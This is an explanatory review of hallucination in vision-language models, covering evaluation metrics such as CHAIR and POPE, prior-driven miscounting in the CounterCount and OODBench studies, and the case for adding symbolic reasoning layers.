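# Hallucination in vision-language models on unfamiliar images, and whether symbolic reasoning can reduce it

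## How vision-language models invent visual facts, and what a symbolic layer could change

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and some text, usually a question, and produces text in reply. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and medical scans, and help robots and vehicles interpret their surroundings. Most replies are fluent and many are right, but some state a visual fact that the picture does not support, such as a bench that isn't there or a green traffic light when the light is red. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, give the example of a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder. When asked to name the bird, a VLM may well answer "parrot", because pirates usually carry parrots, and the wrong answer is as fluent as the right one.

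Unusual images, such as an abnormal scan or a strange obstacle on the road, are often the ones that matter. So it is worth knowing whether VLMs hallucinate more on images unlike those in their training data, and whether placing explicit rules, programs or logic between the image and the answer would help.

### From pixels to words

Most current VLMs have three parts, which *LRCP* (2026) lists as a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. The projector converts those lists into visual tokens, which have the same format as the tokens the language model uses for words and pieces of words.

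*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the image-processing figures for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Its encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Averaging neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each representing a square 56 pixels wide. A small detail, such as a thin extra leg, can affect the answer only if it is still detectable after the averaging.

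The language model takes in the visual tokens and the question together, then generates the reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the reply so far. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

p(reply | image, question) = p(w₁ | image, question) × p(w₂ | image, question, w₁) × …

Nothing in this formula requires a word to have visual support. "Parrot" can get a high probability from the pixels or from the word "pirate", and the output looks the same either way. A wrong word also becomes part of the input for every later word. The usual order of training adds to the problem, because the language model has already learned from a great deal of text about pirates before it receives its first visual token. According to *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*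 (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), developers first train the vision encoder on images and the language model on text, then align the two on images with captions, and finally tune the combination on instructions.

### What counts as a hallucination

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, define a hallucination as content that the image contradicts or fails to support. This includes claims that nobody could check from the image, but not hedges such as "it looks like". The common forms concern objects, attributes, relations and counts. A model may report a dog where there is none, call a blue dress red, place a cup on a table when it is somewhere else, or find two cars where there is one. Papers classify these errors differently. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) puts wrong counts and positions under attributes,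 while Mickus and colleagues have a separate class for misread text.

Omission is different from hallucination, since a caption that leaves out the dog may still contain only true statements. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) includes the omission of essential features in its definition of hallucination. Separating the two is more useful for judging remedies, because the easiest way to reduce false statements is to say less. It therefore helps to measure coverage, the share of true content that remains after a method removes doubtful statements.

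Reasoning wrongly from correctly read facts is a separate kind of error. For example, a model may correctly list three apples and two pears in an image, then report six pieces of fruit. A program can fix the addition, but if the model misreads a pear, the program receives a false input. Recent failure counts suggest that misreading is the larger problem. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models on visual tasks and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring things the picture implies without showing, and 5% to abstract reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tested leading models on elementary tasks, attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception and found that extra reasoning time helped little or not at all on the visual questions.

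### Two ways of counting: CHAIR and POPE

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the measure CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two versions:

CHAIR-i = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIR-s = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

The measure covers 80 kinds of object from COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs. A synonym list maps words such as "man" to "person", and an object counts as present if it appears in the image's labels or in a human-written caption for the image.

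A photograph shows a man and a dog on a bench, with a frisbee on the lawn. A model writes: "A man and his dog sit on a bench next to a bicycle. A frisbee lies on the grass." The caption mentions five objects from the list (person, dog, bench, bicycle, frisbee), and only the bicycle is invented. CHAIR-i is therefore 1/5, or 0.20, and CHAIR-s is 1/2, or 0.50. Li and colleagues count whole captions instead of sentences, so their version of CHAIR-s is 1.00. If the model had stopped after its first sentence, CHAIR-i would have risen to 1/4, even though the mistake is the same. If the lawn were sand, neither score would change, because grass is not on the list.

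CHAIR scores also depend on how the request is worded. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA, an early open VLM, to "generate a short caption" and found invented objects in 32.7% of its captions. When they asked for "a brief description", the average caption grew from 64 to 91 words and the share with invented objects rose to 62.7%.

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) is designed to be a steadier test of object hallucination than earlier methods. It consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. For the other half, random sampling picks any absent object, popular sampling picks the absent objects most frequent in the dataset, and adversarial sampling picks those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Even on the random questions, LLaVA answered yes 95% of the time, so its accuracy was 54%, compared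 with 50% for random guessing.

The test has since become too easy for many models. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected its many labelling errors, which changed how models ranked, but many still scored above 90% on both the yes and the no questions. *DASH* (2025) offers a harder set of images, which lack the object in question but lead even strong models to say it is there. CHAIR is still in regular use. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) computes it on 500 COCO images, and on a second benchmark reports coverage alongside the hallucination rate. But COCO photographs are very familiar images, and the instruction data for many early VLMs came largely from COCO, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how a model handles unusual images.

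### Early findings on causes

In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues suspected that learned word patterns led captioning systems to hallucinate objects. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then compared captioning systems' mistakes with those of both models. Systems that hallucinated more tended to make mistakes like the text-only model's, such as adding a fork to a plate of broccoli.

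Li and colleagues found the same pattern in VLMs. In four models, an average of 42% to 55% of the objects invented in an image were among the ten most common objects in COCO. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

Zhou and colleagues measured three correlates of hallucination. Their co-occurrence score is high when the objects a caption invents often appear in descriptions with the other objects it mentions. Their uncertainty score is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the object's word when generating it, so a word at p = 0.9 scores about 0.1 and a word at p = 0.2 about 1.6. The position score is the word's place in the text divided by the text's length. Invented objects tended to have high uncertainty scores and to appear late in the description. Zhou and colleagues suggest that early mistakes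 accumulate and lead to errors in later words. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reproduced the position effect in three models and argues that the underlying factor may be the context the model builds up, more than length itself.

These correlations don't show whether the model lacked the visual information or had it and failed to use it. Most remedies assume the information was missing, according to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026). In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often each case occurs, using questions about the colour, material and shape of objects. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect whether the visual tokens inside the language model encoded the object and its correct attribute. By their estimate, the evidence was present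 in 84.4% of the errors of one 7-billion-parameter model and 70.0% of another's, or at least 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for the probe's own mistakes. They tested only two fairly small models and three attributes, but the finding fits a follow-up test in which directing more attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not.

### How a strong expectation outweighs a clear picture

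A prior is an assumption the model has before it processes the image, such as that dogs have four legs. A counterfactual image has been edited to make such an assumption false. The CounterCount experiment uses these images to test counting.

Suppose a picture shows a dog with five legs, the prior odds are 99 to 1 for four legs, and the image favours five by 10 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. The combined odds are 99 to 10 for four legs, a probability of about 91%. A model that outputs its most likely answer will therefore answer "four" every time, even though the image is strong evidence for five.

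If blur cuts the image evidence against "four" to 3 to 1, the probability of "four" rises to 97%. If the prior is 999 to 1 and the evidence stays at 10 to 1, the probability is 99%. With the original prior of 99 to 1, "four" remains the more probable answer unless the evidence against it is stronger than 99 to 1.

This is rational as long as the prior matches the images. If 99 of every 100 dogs photographed had four legs and the other had five, "four" would be the right bet. On a test set where half the dogs have five legs, the correct prior is 1 to 1, and the same 10-to-1 evidence should give "five" a probability of 91%. The error comes from applying odds learned on one set of images to another set where they don't hold.

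Do VLMs actually combine information like this? Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open models an image and a text passage that supported different answers, and degraded each by degrees. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of the text's answer = β_T × text evidence + β_V × image evidence + prior log-odds

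The weights β_T and β_V show how strongly a model relies on each source. With no passage and β_V = 1, the equation reduces to the dog calculation. With β_V = 0.5, the model treats 10-to-1 evidence as if it were about 3 to 1. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source, then used them to predict cases with two degraded sources. The equation accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth.

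Their conflicts were between an image and a written passage. Vankadaru and DuTell tested conflicts between images and what the models had learned in training, which is closer to the dog example. They kept only the conflicts where a model gave the expected answer when it had no image. Eleven open models then followed the image 64% to 82% of the time. They followed it less often when the image was more degraded or the prior was stronger, and the two effects were additive in log-odds for nearly every model. Together, though, these effects explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases. So the odds calculation correctly predicts the direction of the effects but is a poor guide to which picture will fool a model. Three leading commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also relied on the image less as it became less clear.

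### Images out of distribution

An out-of-distribution (OOD) image is unlike the images common in the model's training data. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two types of shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), differs between training and test, but the rule linking an image x to its correct answer y, P(y | x), stays the same. Under semantic shift, the test contains categories that were absent from training. For example, X-rays from a new scanner are a covariate shift, while X-rays showing a disease missing from the training labels are a semantic shift. The five-legged dog is a covariate shift because the way to count legs hasn't changed.

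Terminology varies between papers. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) links semantic shift to a change in the relation between input and answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls a change in P(y | x) concept shift, as when a hospital revises its threshold for an "enlarged" heart. A fixed rule can remain correct when the hospital changes scanners, but it becomes wrong when the threshold changes.

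Rohrbach and colleagues found an early sign that unfamiliar images make hallucination worse. They tested captioning systems on a split of COCO in which the pairs of objects in the test captions never appeared together in training. The share of sentences with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for one system and from 15.4% to 21.3% for a simpler one. These were small models with known training data.

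It is hard to establish that an image is OOD for a modern VLM. Most developers do not disclose their training data, as Lin and colleagues point out, and the data are so broad that no closed list of familiar categories exists. Uncurated web images also often overlap with public test sets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a model can therefore look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. OODBench instead uses a working definition based on how well an object fits its scene and how typical it looks. A model can also hallucinate on an ordinary photograph, so an error does not prove that the image was unfamiliar.

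### The case for a symbolic layer

A symbol, which some papers call a concept, is a named and checkable visual fact, such as "contains candles". It is grounded if the image visibly supports it. A symbolic layer computes the answer from symbols, using a set of explicit rules, a program or a logic circuit. Many designs add a verifier, which tests whether the image or other statements support a given symbol or sentence.

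For the five-legged dog, such a system would not ask how many legs the dog has. It would have the VLM mark each leg it finds, and a program would count the marks. The expectation of 99 to 1 attaches to the sentence "dogs have four legs", and a counting program holds no such expectation. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-RuleNet*, offer symbolic rules as an answer to VLMs that hallucinate on out-of-distribution data. The argument that this should reduce hallucination without doing harm elsewhere needs four premises:

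1. VLMs read single symbols more reliably than they answer whole questions.
2. The rules are correct, and they stay correct when the images shift.
3. The checker's errors differ from those of the model it checks.
4. The loss of accuracy is small.

Premise 1 rests on the view that VLMs recognise things well and reason badly, which is the starting point of *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026). *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) contains earlier hints of this. In its test, GPT-4V recognised a whisk beside a knife when the question mentioned a whisk, but called it a fork when it had to name several objects at once. On one part of the test, a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model named 43% of objects correctly one at a time and 32% in groups of five. GPT-4o did better with groups, naming 71% correctly compared with 61% one at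 a time.

The margin has to be wide, because the chance of at least one misreading grows with the number of symbols. If a rule needs five symbols and the model reads each correctly 95% of the time, independently, it reads all five correctly in only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of images. Experiments therefore need to report concept accuracy, the share of images whose symbols the system reads correctly, as well as task accuracy, the share with a correct final answer. A system can also have high task accuracy but low concept accuracy because of a reasoning shortcut, in which it reads the symbols wrongly and still gets the right answers on its training data.

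A computer will apply the rules in premise 2 exactly, even when they are wrong. For example, the rule "cake and candles mean a birthday" would mislabel an anniversary dinner that has both. A language model that writes the rules can also hallucinate in them. Sinha and colleagues show a rule for recognising a type of white blood cell that includes the symbol "presence of allergic response", which never appears in the microscope images.

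Premise 3 concerns whether the checker's misses overlap with the model's errors. Suppose a model makes ten false statements, and a checker normally catches 80% of false statements. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the model's errors, about two false statements get through. If whatever misled the model also misleads the checker, all ten do. Such overlap is plausible. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, on tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. Overlap could also affect Concept-RuleNet, because its verifier is itself a VLM.

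The loss in premise 4 takes different forms in descriptions and yes/no answers. Suppose a description contains eight true statements and two false ones, and a checker deletes both false statements and three true ones. Hallucination falls to zero, but coverage falls to five of the eight true statements, or 62.5%. A yes/no answer has no extra content to delete, so the symbolic layer instead reduces task accuracy when it overrules correct answers.

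## Counting altered body parts and objects: the CounterCount experiment

Asking a model to count the legs of an animal drawn with an extra one is a simple way to test whether its answer comes from the picture. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave this test to five leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They used an image generator to draw common animals from the side and add one leg to each, then kept 91 pictures in which the extra leg was clear. On average, the models gave the right number 2.1% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs. People who looked at a picture for two seconds counted the legs almost perfectly.

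The models made no mistakes on unaltered pictures. The animal pictures made up one of seven tasks, which also included shoe logos with an extra stripe, flags with a missing star and chessboards with a missing piece. Across all seven, accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of the answers matched what common knowledge or the surrounding pattern would suggest. GPT-5, a later model, reached 31% overall but only 4.8% on the animals.

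The cause of these results is somewhat uncertain because every animal had exactly one extra leg. A model could output "four" for a five-legged dog either because it missed a leg while counting or because it relied on the number of legs dogs usually have.

### The design

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger test, with 554 pairs of images, that separates the two explanations better. One image in each pair shows an ordinary subject, and the other is a copy with a single local edit that changes the number of one part. The edited images include a car with six wheels, a spider with four legs, a cottage with three chimneys and a Starbucks logo with two crowns. The viewpoint, lighting and background stay the same. The researchers checked every pair by hand and regenerated those that failed. Both images in a pair are synthetic, so an artificial look alone is unlikely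 to explain a large difference in results between them.

Most of the counts are small because Alzahrani and colleagues wanted errors that the difficulty of counting could not easily explain. Earlier research had found that VLMs count less accurately as the number of objects rises.

Each question has the form "How many legs does this parrot have?" and offers four options, which always include the true number and the usual number. For a parrot with four legs, the options are two, three, four and five. In a second version of the test, the model gets no options and completes a sentence with the number. The researchers avoided yes/no questions because VLMs tend to answer yes.

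For comparison, 25 people who had passed a ten-image trial answered the multiple-choice question for each image. They had at most 25 seconds per image, and their majority answer counted as the human answer. The human score is therefore the accuracy of a screened panel, and a single person would probably make a few more mistakes.

The 16 models are 14 open ones from the Qwen and Gemma families and two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. In the main test, all answered with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

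### The usual number as the wrong answer

The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the edited ones, while the human panel scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images (96.9%) but got 47.5% on the edited ones, behind open models such as Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%). A high score on ordinary images is weak evidence that a model counts, since recalling the usual number gives the same answer.

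On the edited images, 39.1% of the models' answers were the usual number and 11.4% were another wrong number, so the usual number made up 77% of the errors. Random choice among the three wrong options would have made it about 33%. Ordinary miscounting would not produce this pattern either. Miscounting the parrot's four legs by one gives "three" or "five", and a model would have to miss half the legs to reach "two". The results were similar when the models had no options to choose from, with 46.8% of answers right and 39.3% the usual number.

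Poor counting still contributes to the errors. Accuracy on the edited images fell from 69% when the true number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on the ordinary images showed no such decline, presumably because the usual number was the correct answer for those images, however many parts the subject had. The two causes can also combine, since parts that are hard to count are weak evidence in the odds calculation.

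Missing parts led to more errors than added ones. The models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when the edit removed something, such as one of four legs, and 22% to 36% of the time when it added something. Results also varied greatly by subject. For insects, spiders and similar creatures, 73% of answers were the usual number and 20% were right, compared with 9% and 82% for houses. A weaker bias toward the usual number makes sense for houses, since cottages vary in how many chimneys they have, while spiders have eight legs.

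This variation also means that the rise from 2% in 2025 to 49.5% in 2026 may not reflect progress. Vo and colleagues' animal test uses only animals with extra legs, while CounterCount mixes hard subjects with easy ones and often changes the number by more than one.

The 49.5% figure also does not describe the best models of late 2026. On the elementary tasks of *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 67% of questions correctly on a single try and GPT-5.6 Luna answered 76%, even at maximum reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 98%. It is not known how far such a model's accuracy would fall on CounterCount's edited images.

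### What sets off the usual answer

Alzahrani and colleagues then changed one thing at a time to find out what makes a model give the usual number. The table gives the average effects on multiple-choice answers about the edited images, in percentage points.

| Change | Models | Correct answers | Usual-number answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject's name with a general word | 16 | almost no change | almost no change |
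| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that the image may be altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Switch on step-by-step reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The gap between the models and the human panel on edited images is 48 points, and no single change closes as much as a tenth of it.

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question hardly changed accuracy, so the picture of a parrot is enough by itself to prompt the answer "two legs". Accuracy did fall, from 17.1% to 12.6%, when Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name at the top of each picture.

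If recognising the subject triggers the usual answer, making the subject harder to recognise should help. The researchers blurred everything in the image except the parts to be counted. This helped only a little. One reason may be that the parts themselves often reveal the subject, as a bird's leg does.

Vo and colleagues found a much larger effect when they removed the background altogether. Accuracy on their seven tasks rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, while the share of expected answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. About half of the answers that moved away from the expected one became correct and the other half became different mistakes, so weakening the prior does not guarantee a correct count.

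When models were warned that some images were altered and told, "Count only what you actually see," their average accuracy rose to 53.8%. The human panel's score barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.8%. Vo and colleagues found even smaller gains from telling models not to rely on prior knowledge (1.9 points) and from asking them to double-check (2.7 points).

They also tried a much stronger hint on the animals. The model received two labelled example pictures, one of an animal with four legs and one with five, and a note that the animal it was asked about had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. With o4-mini, the usual number fell from 97% of answers to 13%, but accuracy only reached 8.3%. Most of o4-mini's answers were now other wrong numbers, so the prior was not the only obstacle for that model.

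Alzahrani and colleagues tested reasoning on a small and a large model from each of two open model families, running each model once. The gain of 3.8 points is modest given the limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. In Vo and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on some of the questions rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell as it got longer still.

Increasing model size alone does not seem to solve the problem. Larger models did better within most of the open families, but in the Gemma 3 family accuracy fell as size increased. Vo and colleagues had earlier found that larger models were more biased in two older families, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL.

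### Is the right count somewhere inside the model?

A model that outputs "four" may have failed to encode the extra leg, or it may have encoded the leg but not used it. A better question can help only in the second case.

Alzahrani and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They measured how much weight the model gave, just before it answered, to the visual tokens covering the edited part. Correct answers came with 35% more attention to those tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20% more in Gemma 3 4B. This is only a correlation. A large, obvious extra wheel might both draw more attention and make the wheels easier to count.

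So the researchers doubled or tripled the weight of the relevant tokens in a selected 5% to 10% of the units that compute attention. The model then rescaled all the weights to sum to one. If those tokens had 10% of the attention, doubling their weight would raise their share to 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 18%. In some settings, the researchers also hid the rest of the image from those units. All 14 open models improved, by 0.9 to 5.8 points. Since the intervention adds no new visual information, the models must already have had some usable evidence about the count.

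The average gain of 3.3 points is small, even though it comes from the best of 12 settings for each model and relies on hand-drawn boxes to tell the model where to look. A real user would not have these boxes. The experiment shows that the models leave some evidence unused, but not that this explains most of their errors.

Vo and colleagues have more direct evidence from one small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. They trained a probe to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. It was right 95.3% of the time using the vision encoder's output and 89.1% using the last layer of the language model. When asked the same question, the full model was right 49.7% of the time, no better than chance, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

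Two details weaken this striking result. The five-legged images came from an extra round of editing, so the probe could have learned to detect traces of the editing as well as the leg. And when the researchers replaced the animals with four or five plain rectangles, the probe was right 99.4% of the time and the full model only 65.5%. Rectangles have no usual number, so much of this model's failure to use what it encodes has nothing to do with its prior about animals, though that prior makes the failure worse.

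This result and Veikherman and colleagues' similar results for other attributes are fairly strong evidence that small VLMs often encode more information than their answers reflect. Outside researchers can't run the same probes on commercial models.

### Would narrower questions help?

If a model encodes the fifth leg but answers "four" because that is the usual number, a different question might get the right answer. The natural question for a symbolic layer to use is whether the animal has four legs.

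Vo and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", with similar ones for the logos, flags and other subjects. The models were right every time on the original images but only 25% of the time on the edited ones, where the correct answer was always no and random guessing would have scored 50%. The tendency of VLMs to say yes probably explains some of these errors, so it would be useful to ask about five legs as well. Even so, a rule applied to these answers would be using a false fact for about three-quarters of the edited images.

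Rewording the question also made little difference. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on 197 matched pairs from Vo and colleagues' test. The model counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary images, and it gave the same answer for 131 of the altered versions. When the prompt was "Count the legs of this animal" instead of a "how many" question, the model kept its answer in 120 of 132 cases.

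Having the model mark each leg for a program to count may be more promising. But accuracy did not improve significantly when Vo and colleagues prompted models to locate the parts before counting them. Models with special training in pointing and counting did far better on the altered animals. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters, was right 74% of the time, and two versions of Molmo were right 46% and 49%, compared with 2.1% for the five leading models.

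A small model trained for the task beat much larger general ones, and training mattered more than prompt wording. But the advantage did not extend to every task. The same three specialised models averaged 15% on altered logos and 6% on a task that asked about one odd cell in a patterned grid. The component that finds things for a program to count may therefore work well for legs but badly for logos.

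Another option is to change the model's expectations through training. In *DreamRealm*, Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) start from a model's wrong answers and edit each image to make the wrong answer true. If a model says there are four birds in a picture of three, an image editor could add a bird. The model then trains on both pictures with the same question and has to match each answer to its picture, which it can't do by relying on a fixed expectation.

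They trained three open models this way on 43,483 edited images with answers, and results improved in 16 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy on one benchmark's questions about number rose by 1.5 to 4.5 points. Basing the edits on the model's own mistakes seems to matter. For Qwen3.5-9B, training on such edits raised accuracy on a hallucination benchmark from 71.6% to 80.0%, while random edits left it at 70.8%. These are general benchmarks, so they don't show how much the training would help with a five-legged dog. The method also requires access to the model's weights, whereas a symbolic layer on top of a commercial VLM does not.

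### Miscounting without a usual number

The subjects in CounterCount have a well-known number of parts. Many things that people count have no such number, and errors in counting them look different. For example, one question in *Humanity's First Exam* asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them, and knowing about mugs doesn't help answer it.

Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 173 of 303 counting failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, as expected from plain miscounting. Only 8% of all wrong answers came from solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge agreed on 84% of cases. But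 the judges had only the question, image and answer, which don't show whether the model failed to encode an object or encoded it and left it out of the count, so "perception" here may cover both.

More reasoning hardly helped with counting. The test groups its 544 questions into families of four similar ones, and its strictest score requires a model to answer every question in a family correctly on all four attempts. Going from low to maximum reasoning effort raised that score by 26.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols by fixed rules, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects.

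That difference complicates the case for symbolic reasoning. Programs are best at manipulating symbols by fixed rules, but current models also improve a lot at this just by reasoning longer. A program that adds up the mugs would not fix most of the counting errors unless something else found the mugs more reliably.

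## Ordinary objects in unlikely settings: the OODBench tests

An image can also be unfamiliar because of the objects it shows or the places where they appear. Captioning systems, the predecessors of today's VLMs, already had trouble with unfamiliar objects. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested several systems trained to write captions on COCO. They compared the systems' captions for COCO photographs with those for out-of-domain photographs from NoCaps, which has many kinds of object that COCO does not label. The table shows the share of captions with at least one invented object.

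| System | Image-text pairs in pre-training | COCO | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL Base | 6.5 million | 10.0% | 21.2% |
| OFA Large | 21 million | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| BLIP Large | 129 million | 8.8% | 10.5% |

The NoCaps scores use a list of 139 object types, and the COCO scores use a list of 80. A longer list can catch more invented objects, which may explain some of the increase, but it doesn't explain why the increase was 11 points for VinVL and less than 2 for the others.

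Broader training is a more likely reason. Dai and colleagues also built their own captioning system, and 33.5% of its NoCaps captions mentioned objects that weren't in the image. Training it on three million image-text pairs from the web lowered the rate to 14.5%. But a common training step that rewards similarity to human captions raised VinVL's rate on NoCaps from 21.2% to 32.1%.

### How OODBench picks its questions

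Lin and colleagues built OODBench from photographs in which mostly familiar kinds of object appear in unfamiliar ways. An object counts as OOD if it is unrelated to the photograph's main subject, such as a handbag at the edge of a tennis match, or has an unusual form, such as a crushed car. The photographs are unedited, unlike CounterCount's. They come from COCO, from LVIS, which has finer object labels, and from the driving collections nuScenes and Cityscapes.

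Two older image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, select the objects. Models of this kind learn by contrast: they receive images and captions and learn to score the true pairs above the mismatched ones. In theory, a perfectly trained model's score is

score(image, caption) = τ × log [p(caption | image) ÷ p(caption)] + b(image)

where τ is a constant and b depends only on the image. The score is high when the image makes the caption much more likely than it would otherwise be. Suppose "a dog" fits 2% of all images, and a particular photograph raises that probability to 60%. The ratio is 30. A barely visible dog might raise it only to 6%, a ratio of 3, and would get a lower score.

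A selector flags an object if the score for the object's own category is below a threshold or if any other category scores higher. Objects that both selectors flag are "hard", and those that only one flags are "simple". The researchers then inspected a sample by hand.

As written, the second rule is very broad. If a photograph shows a person, a dog and a bench, only one of them can score highest, so the rule flags the other two. This may be why COCO's 5,000 validation photographs yielded 5,079 hard cases and 3,986 simple ones, or almost two cases per photograph in total. Many of these objects are probably just not the main subject of their photograph.

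Each case has two questions, "Does this image contain a [class]?" and "Does this image not contain a [class]?", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The benchmark has about 40,000 questions, 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard, after the largest groups were randomly thinned.

### Results for ten models

Lin and colleagues tested eight open models and two commercial ones, Gemini and GPT-4o. All ten are now old. Every model scored 22 to 33 points lower on the hard questions than on in-distribution ones. GPT-4o's score fell from 92% to 65%.

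In a second test, the models answered questions about whether an object was present, how many there were, and whether one kind of object outnumbered another. The table gives average accuracy across the ten models.

| Question | In-distribution | Simple OOD | Hard OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test: is it there? | 90% | 69% | 63% |
| Second test: is it there? | 87% | 74% | 59% |
| How many are there? | 44% | 38% | 32% |
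| Are there more of A than of B? | 28% | 26% | 21% |

The comparison score is low partly because a model earns the point only if it also counts correctly. The shift lowered the models' scores more for recognising objects than for counting or comparing them.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. Gemini's accuracy on the hard questions rose from 64% to 73%, and InternVL2-8B's from 59% to 69%. But GPT-4o did worse on the hard questions, and its accuracy on in-distribution ones fell from 92% to 78%.

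### How much of the gap comes from selection?

OODBench selects objects to which image-text models give low scores, then finds that other image-text models also do poorly on them. Some of the tested models are closely related to the models used to select the objects. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, has a CLIP image encoder, so if CLIP represents an object weakly, LLaVA-NeXT's language model is likely to receive a weak representation of it too.

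Selection like this can produce a large accuracy gap without any shift in the data. Suppose a VLM answers 100 ordinary questions from the same source and gets 90 right. A selector flags 20 of the questions, including eight of the ten the VLM got wrong. The VLM's accuracy is 60% (12 of 20) on the flagged questions and 97.5% (78 of 80) on the rest.

Selection can also concentrate labelling mistakes. If an image is labelled "spoon" but contains no spoon, a good selector will give "spoon" a low score, and the case will enter the benchmark as a hard one. This is a real concern for LVIS, where all ten models scored between 35% and 49% on the hard questions, below the 50% expected from guessing. The models must often have answered "no" about objects labelled as present. Either they systematically missed these objects, or some of the labels are wrong or ambiguous.

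The tested models also scored highest when one selector chose the objects and much lower with two. With three, scores rose again for all but one model. Lin and colleagues chose two, partly because they took the low scores to mean that the questions were closer to what is truly OOD for VLMs. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since it uses the models' failures to choose the questions they are tested on.

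OODBench reports several checks in reply. The first replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other selectors, GroupViT and LiT. Accuracy on the resulting COCO questions changed by at most 2.2 points in four VLMs, so the result does not depend on the original two selectors. But the replacements also learned to match images with text, so they may share the same weaknesses.

The second check is the strongest, because it does not use the models' scores on the benchmark. Lin and colleagues applied their selection rules to COCO's training photographs. Then, in the training data of 50 open models that had used COCO, they searched the text attached to each photograph for any mention of the flagged object. For 49 of the 50 models, they could be confident that the text mentioned it in no more than 5% of cases. With a limit of 2%, the number fell to 27. They also compared the flagged training and test cases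 statistically and found them similar enough for the result to carry over to the test photographs.

This is good evidence that the models seldom learned to name these objects in these scenes. It would be more informative alongside the same figure for the in-distribution objects. It also shows that the shift is mild in one respect, since the models had trained on the photographs in the check and only the pairing of a photograph with a minor object's name was unfamiliar.

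The researchers also tested whether chance could explain the performance drop in Gemini and GPT-4o, whose training data are secret. They shuffled the in-distribution and OOD labels 2,000 times, and no shuffle produced a drop as large as the real one. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test can't show whether the drop came entirely from how the images were selected.

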